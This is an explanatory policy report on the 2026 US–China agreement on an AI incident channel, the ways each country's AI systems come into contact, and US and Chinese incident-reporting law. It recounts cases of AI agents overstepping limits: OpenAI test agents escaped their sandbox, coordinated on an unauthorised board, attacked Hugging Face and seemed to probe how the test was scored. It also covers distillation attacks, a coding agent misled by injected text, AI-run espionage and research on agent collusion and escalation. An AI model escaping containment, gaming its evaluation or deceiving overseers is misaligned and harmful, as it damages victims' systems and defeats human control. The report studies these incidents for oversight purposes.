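# US–China oversight of interactions between frontier AI systems: who is notified and who can verify

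## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). The agreement came out of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which also led to a regular dialogue between the two governments on AI's risks and benefits. Officials in either country could use the channel to warn their counterparts that an AI system had done serious damage or was about to. American and Chinese companies build the world's leading AI models, and people in each country use models from the other, so an incident that starts in one country could also affect the other.

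The two governments have published only a few sentences about the channel. Most other details come from interviews and speeches by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and from news reports of what each side said after their leaders met.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is one such model. President Donald Trump's administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The texts on the US–China channel use SI as another name for AI, although elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a machine that surpasses all humans.

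An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps and with little supervision. An agent asked to find a cheaper supplier might search the web, write to vendors and fill in order forms without a person approving each step. An interaction is any contact in which an AI system from one country queries, attacks, negotiates with or responds to a system from the other, or relays a user's request to it. If an American buyer's agent exchanges offers with a Chinese vendor's agent, that exchange is an interaction. Almost all interactions are harmless.

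An incident is an interaction or a failure that causes serious harm, could soon cause it, or could look like a hostile act. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent gets out of the test environment and starts to probe a Chinese power company's network. Nobody in Washington ordered this, but engineers in China see only an intrusion from an American address. The Center for International Security and Strategy, a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that where mistrust is already deep, AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation".

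A notification is an official message from one government telling the other about an incident. For instance, Washington might tell Beijing that the intruder is a runaway test and that the company is shutting it down. Attribution means establishing which model, operator and state are behind an action, for instance by tracing the traffic at the power company back to one laboratory's servers. Verification means checking a government's claim against evidence that does not depend on trusting that government. Beijing could, for example, compare the times in Washington's message with its own network logs.

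Washington and Beijing have not published a shared vocabulary of this kind, and it is unclear whether they have agreed on any terms privately. Before their first talks on AI this year, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to settle "some basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

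### From the May summit to the September fact sheet

US and Chinese officials had held only one formal dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The dialogue lapsed when the US administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another.

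Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The clearest official statement on AI came from China. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not say who would take part or when it would take place.

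Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets Washington's meaning as competition manageable enough to bring economic and political gains. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, included limits on competition itself and respect for China's "core interests". The two governments could also differ over the meaning of "incident", which neither has publicly defined.

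By July, four sources had told Reuters that Bessent would lead the AI talks for the United States. This gave the Treasury the role that the National Security Council and the State Department had held in 2024. It also tied AI to trade, because Bessent was negotiating tariffs and investment with the same counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two teams met on the weekend before Xi's visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues" and called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

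Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used that weekend to press for the channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes the American proposal as an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Bessent later said his talks with He had covered AI agents slipping out of control and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

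Trump himself sounded less eager. Before the summit he wrote on social media that SI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. Xi, speaking at the White House on 24 September, called on both countries to keep the development of AI "always under human control". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. When the talks closed on 25 September, they seemed to have produced no result on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that afternoon in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement".

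The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces that the two countries "established" a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". It says the "next exchange will occur by November 2026" and that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces these passages.

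By the White House's account, the dialogue already existed on 25 September, and the word "next" suggests that Washington counted the talks between Bessent and He as its first session. But the channel had yet to be built, and no date had been set for it.

Beijing did not comment immediately, but gave its own account on Saturday 26 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced the channel, together with faster work on military crisis communications, so the White House is not the only source for the agreement. The White House had also announced that both leaders agreed to use the new name. According to the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Chinese spokesperson attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but did not adopt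 it.

Trump played the subject down, telling reporters that the leaders had not spent much time on it and that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### From October to the eve of the Miami summit

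In an interview Axios published on 3 October, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process to China for cases where something goes wrong with AI, and he thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The interview is the best evidence of how far the channel had come by then. Eight days after the fact sheet, Bessent had not yet proposed to China the American idea of rules for using the channel.

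Bessent also gave his view of why China was interested. He thought that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" (models that anyone may download and adapt). He described the turning point as a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is one American official's reading of Chinese motives, and he has an interest in presenting Chinese models as the greater danger.

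Bessent discussed the channel again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries Reuters' account of his prepared remarks. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release.

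The fact sheet referred to "SI incidents", without the word "serious". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a minor outlet's article of 17 November, Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models". If that wording is exact, the warning would come from the government of the country that made the model. That would not settle who reports an incident when a third party runs a downloaded Chinese model on servers in America or elsewhere.

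Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relayed by Global Times (2026). The Chinese side also said the two countries had jointly pledged to cooperate more on AI and agreed to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Bloomberg reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, carried by The Straits Times, that the United States had not yet published its own account of the talks.

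American officials described the results in interviews instead. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same day Trump announced "joint guardrails", and he had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In these reports, neither man mentioned the incident channel.

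Whether the exchange due by November took place depends on what counts as one. In September The Korea Times took the fact sheet's phrase to mean the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent's New York speech fits that reading. If so, the leaders' own conversation, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio at Trump's side, met the deadline. The phrase may instead have meant a working session with delegations, an agenda and some exchange on how to test models, as Bessent had led his audience to expect. Bloomberg's report describes an afternoon of talks and an impromptu lunch but mentions no separate AI session, and neither government is known to have named a delegation or published a result. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but a session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue remains unconfirmed.

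The public record of contacts between the two militaries over the same weeks is much clearer. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Even these contacts produce results slowly. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing had made public after the September visit, and differing views within the US administration were delaying it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

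According to that article, published on 3 December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As far as public reporting shows, neither government had by then announced a preparatory meeting on AI, a text for the leaders to adopt or an opening date for the channel.

### The two sides' wordings compared

No joint text on the channel has appeared. The table sets the American statements beside the Chinese ones.

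| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House announced as a joint choice | "Artificial intelligence", with respect for the American wording, as quoted in Al Bayan |
| Purpose of talking | September: to exchange views on "risks and benefits". November: to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", in Bessent's speech | May: to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", in Guo's briefing |
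| Incident channel | September: "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". November: a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents | September: a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported both governments' accounts |
| Human control | November: "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", in Bessent's speech | November: AI must always remain under human control, in Xi's remarks to Trump |

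The two sides hold similar views on human control but differ most on the purpose of the talks. In May, Guo spoke of improving the governance of AI for the common welfare of the international community, while Kratsios opposes any step toward global governance. A communication line used only for warnings between the two capitals can satisfy both, but Kratsios's objection would apply to a joint body with powers to inspect.

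### What the published terms leave out

A government that wanted to use the channel tomorrow would find these points unsettled in public:

- The operator. Public statements do not name who would staff the channel, as EconoTimes observed. Bessent negotiated it, but that does not make the Treasury the office that answers at three in the morning, and Beijing has named no contact point either.
- The trigger. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan pointed out. The American proposal before the summit concerned threats to national security, and Bessent's later word was "serious". Neither tells an official whether a runaway test that has so far broken nothing should set off a warning.
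- The content. It is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other, as Berkowitz noted. A warning might name the model, the company and the systems at risk, or it might consist of one sentence.
- The deadline. Bessent wants warnings to be prompt. No published term turns that into hours or days, or requires the receiving government to reply.
- The means of checking. Nothing in the quoted terms obliges the government that sends a warning to supply evidence, or allows the other to test the account. The Shenzhen pledge on military decisions has the same gap: neither side has explained how it will work, as reported by Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

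## How American and Chinese AI systems come into contact

American and Chinese AI systems come into contact in four main ways. A company in one country can relay its users' requests to a model made in the other, or train its own model on that model's answers. An agent can enter a computer system in the other country. Agents from both countries can deal with each other, for instance as buyer and seller. Military systems can meet at sea or in the air. The kind of contact determines who notices an incident first, and so who could start a notification.

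| Contact | Who can observe it | Who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Relay or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | The company that sends the requests, and the company whose model answers them, once it links the accounts | The users whose requests travel abroad, and both governments unless a company or an intelligence agency tells them |
| An agent enters a foreign system | The victim sees the intrusion. The agent's operator and the company hosting the model can see its actions if they keep logs and read them | The victim often cannot tell who sent the agent, or why. The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, sees nothing |
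| Agents deal with each other | Each operator sees its own agent's side, and a marketplace that hosts the deal sees the messages | Each operator is blind to the other agent's instructions, and regulators see mainly their own country's part |
| Military systems meet | Each armed force, through its own sensors and records | AI companies and the public. Each force is also blind to the other's software and orders |

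Relaying has the fullest public record of the four, though nearly all of it comes from one American company.

### Kimi's customers and Claude's answers

On 10 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of covertly extracting the abilities of its model Claude. The accusation takes up the last part of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company distils another's model secretly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

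According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, forwarded requests from some Kimi customers to Claude without telling them, then displayed Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to train its own models.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Moonshot allegedly sent the requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. In one ten-day period Anthropic counted almost 300,000 relayed requests, or about 56 per account. An ordinary customer might easily send that many, fewer than six a day, so a single account would have revealed little about the network. Anthropic says it traces suspicious accounts back to one organisation rather than banning them one by one.

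The company also attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. This separate count covers all of Moonshot's distillation and does not show how many Kimi customers received answers from Claude.

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, allegedly relayed requests more selectively, picking out users who reached its models through other companies' coding tools and sending some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest distillation attack it has measured, though it does not describe Alibaba relaying customers' requests. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning step by step and used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

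| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

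Anthropic's allegations cover roughly 190 million exchanges in total, as Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. In its first public allegations, published in February as *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The division between companies is less certain than the table suggests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services (middlemen that resell access to American models) work for several Chinese customers. Anthropic had to decide which company each request came from. It also had no count for SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Buying transcripts requires no contact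 with the American model, so it leaves no traffic for the developer to detect.

### Chinese data on an American company's servers

A relayed request carries whatever the user typed or uploaded. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic says, this included surveillance video of one person. A user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and who thought they were using Kimi, asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities and institutes tied to a state-owned defence electronics group. Another Kimi user, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned enterprise, exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

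DeepSeek's relaying allegedly exposed the specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme, as well as requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force. An IT operator outside both countries, who was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, sent valid credentials for a government database. A relay between an American and a Chinese company can therefore create an incident for a third government that has no part in the channel between Washington and Beijing.

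An American's conversation with a Chinese model could also, in principle, end up back in the United States with a different company. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' sessions to Claude to produce training data, though Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to those users. Many of the sessions came through services that Americans and Europeans commonly use to access a choice of models. The sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, but Anthropic had no indication that Americans were among them.

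The people best placed to object did not know about the forwarding. Moonshot knew whose requests it was forwarding and where it was sending them. Anthropic could read the requests it received, but did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities "where appropriate", but does not specify what it shared from this one. If Anthropic gave the Chengdu material to US officials, they knew of the leak before Chinese officials did.

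### Beijing's public denials and its reported inquiry

China's government had already rejected the broader charge of distillation. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning about it. Asked for comment the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Chinese AI came from the country's own growing strength in science. She urged Washington to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China" and called for more cooperation between the two countries (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*). The commerce ministry said the accusations had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through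 Claude, Anthropic Says*.

On 11 September, the day after Anthropic's report, an AFP journalist asked Mao about a different claim in it, that operators linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to gather information on Uyghurs in Syria, religious communities and Chinese diaspora groups. Mao said she was not familiar with the specifics and that China opposed attempts to "throw mud" at it (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2026*, 2026). Her answer may be the closest thing available to an official response to the report, but neither she nor the journalist mentioned Moonshot, DeepSeek or relayed data.

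Beijing seems to have privately taken the relay claims seriously. On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The administration regulates the internet, licenses AI services and polices the transfer of data abroad. It summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named, then concentrated on these two. Officials visited their offices and interviewed senior executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. They were reportedly worried that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States, possibly in breach of China's data security laws.

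The inquiry was still open on 22 September, and the regulator had not decided on a penalty. Stan says that neither company had commented and that her outlet had not verified the report. She also notes that Alibaba's campaign, by far the largest, was not the focus. The likely reason is that Alibaba is accused of taking answers out of an American model, while Moonshot and DeepSeek are accused of putting other people's secrets into one. Washington objects mainly to taking the answers and Beijing to sharing the secrets, so the two governments could send each other different notifications about the same events.

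The inquiry is consistent with Bessent's account in October, when he said that Kimi's leak of sensitive data to Anthropic was the turning point in China's interest in a notification process. Beijing has not confirmed his account, but it is plausible from the dates alone, since the reported inquiry came to light days before the two governments agreed on the channel.

### How far the allegations can be trusted

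Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story ran in The Business Times as *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Anthropic competes with all the companies it accuses and would gain from tighter limits on Chinese rivals. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as NDTV Profit notes. Its report gives counts and descriptions of the distillation campaigns but no logs that an outsider could examine.

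Some of the details are still hard to dismiss. SenseTime allegedly had Claude write the distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba allegedly used it to help build internal infrastructure for developing models. If so, Anthropic could read the instructions and code, which are much better evidence of purpose than a large volume of traffic.

Other American sources make similar claims, although they are not fully independent. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Five are also on Anthropic's list; the agencies add StepFun and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They also say Moonshot drew heavily on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to train Kimi K3, whereas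 Anthropic's description of the Moonshot campaign mentions only its Opus models. The agencies may have had other information, or one of the accounts may be incomplete.

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of the campaign to individuals connected with Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports both this statement and Moonshot's earlier denial that it had developed its models through distillation. It also reports an anonymously sourced claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, but notes that nobody has published server logs or training data that would establish this.

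Server records at Moonshot and DeepSeek could settle whether the relay took place, because they would show whether a customer's request went to Kimi or to Claude. China's regulator can demand those records, but Anthropic cannot. The regulator has published nothing so far, and the relay remains an allegation by Anthropic, which saw only its own side of the exchange.

### Agents that enter foreign systems

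The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent may notice it, but the developer who can explain it may be on the other side of the world. In four recent cases, the explanation came days to months after the event.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that a group it calls GTG-1002 was running with Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a small number of decisions.

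Anthropic spent about ten days after the detection working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts, warning affected organisations and coordinating with authorities. The public learned of it in November, around two months after the detection. If the attribution is right, people working for the Chinese state used an American model, but there was no interaction between the two countries' AI systems. A victim who discovered only that Claude was involved would have had evidence pointing to an American company, although the people directing the campaign were allegedly Chinese.

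Contact can also run in the other direction. On 8 September 2026 the American security firm Calif said it had built an AI-assisted hacking tool that could get into personal accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Calif had directly warned WeChat's owner, Tencent, which said it had fixed the weakness. This account comes from a question AFP asked Mao at her briefing on 9 September. According to China's Foreign Ministry, she again said she was not familiar with the specifics. If both companies' statements are accurate, the weakness was fixed before either government needed to act.

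The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of an intrusion that no person ordered. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment, and the agents broke into the company's systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage give this sequence:

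- 11–13 July: the agents attack. Hugging Face is in a position to see the intrusion, while OpenAI has yet to connect it with its own test.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish theirs the same day.

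METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents seemed to METR to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

No Chinese company or system was involved in the Hugging Face attack. If the runaway test had hit a Chinese company instead, investigators there would have spent the following week with evidence of a large, coordinated intrusion from the United States. American officials could have asked OpenAI about it, passed its honest denial on to Beijing, and then had to withdraw it days later. A fast communication channel would not have prevented this, because OpenAI would not yet have known that its test was responsible.

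The Australian case took much longer to reach the affected government. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received word of it on 10 September, 84 days later. This case is also outside US–China relations, and Australia and the United States are close allies with established channels for sharing security information. The delay matters because evidence on both sides may disappear in the meantime, and because a government that discovers an intrusion itself weeks later is likely to ask why nobody warned it sooner. What a developer must report to its own government, and how soon, is a separate question of national law.

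### Agents that deal with each other

Agents can also meet as buyer and seller, or as contributors to the same software. No serious incident of this kind between American and Chinese agents appears to be publicly known, so the risks have to be judged from experiments and from older forms of automation.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides failures among interacting AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the agents have compatible goals but fail to act together, as when two logistics agents each wait for the other to release a shipment. In conflict, their goals are incompatible, and each may threaten or deceive the other to achieve its own. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when two pricing agents learn to keep prices high. The report's central argument is that a system can be safe when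 tested alone and still contribute to a failure when it interacts with others. A developer can therefore learn little from its own safety tests about how an American agent will behave with a Chinese one.

Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had American and Chinese language models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, bargain with each other over consumer goods. Some models consistently got better deals than others, and some buyers agreed to spend more than their budget. An imbalance like this would cost a customer money even if no one had attacked either system. But a Chinese exporter that kept getting worse deals from an American buyer's agent might suspect manipulation, and would have trouble proving it or ruling it out.

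In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research simulated a marketplace for agents and found that the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and newer ones may bargain better.

When many automated systems react to each other at high speed, reconstructing events is slow even inside one country. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent and back up within minutes. The two US market regulators could demand complete trading records from the exchanges, but still took almost five months to publish their explanation. If the trading systems had belonged to American and Chinese firms, each country's regulators could have compelled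 only part of the evidence.

Software development offers more direct opportunities for manipulation. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies accused of distillation, fed misleading text to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product. The episode is small, and the account rests on the agencies' word.

It can also be hard to say which country an agent comes from. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude, an American model, along with other companies' models, to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps aimed at Americans. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. If personas like these began negotiating with other agents, it would be unclear whether the government that oversees the model's developer or the one with power over the operator should answer for them.

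### Military systems that meet in the field

American and Chinese forces already operate close to each other in the South China Sea and the western Pacific, and both use uncrewed vehicles. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while a US Navy survey vessel was nearby to recover it. The Pentagon called this an unlawful seizure. China's defence ministry said its sailors had removed an unidentified object that could endanger shipping. China returned the drone after five days.

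The drone was a research device that measured water conditions, and the encounter involved no frontier AI. People on both ships could see what happened, yet the two governments gave incompatible accounts. If two autonomous vehicles met, there might be no crew present. Each side would have its own sensor recordings and could inspect its own vehicle's software, but would have to guess whether the other vehicle's manoeuvre came from an order, a design choice or a fault.

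Experiments give some reason to worry about systems that recommend or choose military actions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five language models control of eight imaginary nations in a simulated crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they chose to use nuclear weapons. Those models are several generations old, and the simulation left out the officers who would normally decide whether to act on a model's recommendation. The study shows that interactions between such systems can escalate, but not how likely this is in a real military.

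In the cases involving Moonshot, GTG-1002 and Hugging Face, a private company held evidence and eventually published it. That would probably not happen after a military encounter. The developer of a model used in a weapon may not have access to its logs, and the armed forces that do have access will be reluctant to reveal what their sensors can detect.

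## How an incident reaches the developer's own government

The US government can warn China about a runaway American AI agent only if someone has told it about the incident, and the Chinese government depends on Chinese companies in the same way. No US federal law in force appears to require an AI developer to report an incident simply because its model caused it, but three states have passed laws requiring the company that trained a model to report serious incidents to a state office. China places the duty mainly on the organisation whose network is affected, which must alert the authorities within hours.

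### The state laws

California's law is the oldest of the three and has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

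Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The law means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, because a model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control.
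- The loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network and copied some files before anyone stopped it. If nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, the agent's developer would probably have to tell California only if the agent had also deceived the developer.

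New York and Illinois use almost the same definition but allow much less time. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's.

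Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It also copies California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the duty to hire independent auditors begins a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

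A company that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can incur these penalties, so $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the three laws set no fine for them.

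The reports can be brief. A developer gives the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and also indicates on the states' reporting forms whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of the laws requires the company to list the foreign systems its model reached or to hand over logs, so an official drafting a warning to Beijing would need to ask the company for both. New York and Illinois make this easier by requiring large developers to register three named contacts who answer government enquiries.

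### Federal rules and voluntary promises

The main federal reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), would require the victim of an incident to report it. Congress passed the law in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a regulation that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has yet to bring into force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing its September target. The rule was still at the White House on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

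Under the rule, organisations in 16 critical sectors, including energy, health care and information technology, would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, puts the number of organisations covered at about 316,000. CISA could subpoena information from those that fail to report, and take them to court.

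If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would therefore have to report the incident, whoever was behind the agent. The agent's developer would have to report only if its own systems had also suffered a substantial incident. Until the rule takes effect, CISA only encourages private organisations to report.

Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that two older federal duties already apply to some companies. Defence contractors with security clearance must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. Listed companies must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The SEC duty would apply to Anthropic once its shares were publicly traded. But it concerns harm that matters to investors, and an agent's intrusion into a foreign network might cost its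 developer very little.

The federal government also reviews AI models. Bessent told Brown that these reviews are voluntary, but that the administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory presses ahead despite safety concerns. A review may show officials that a model is good at hacking, but it does not oblige the developer to notify them when an agent built on that model breaks into a computer system.

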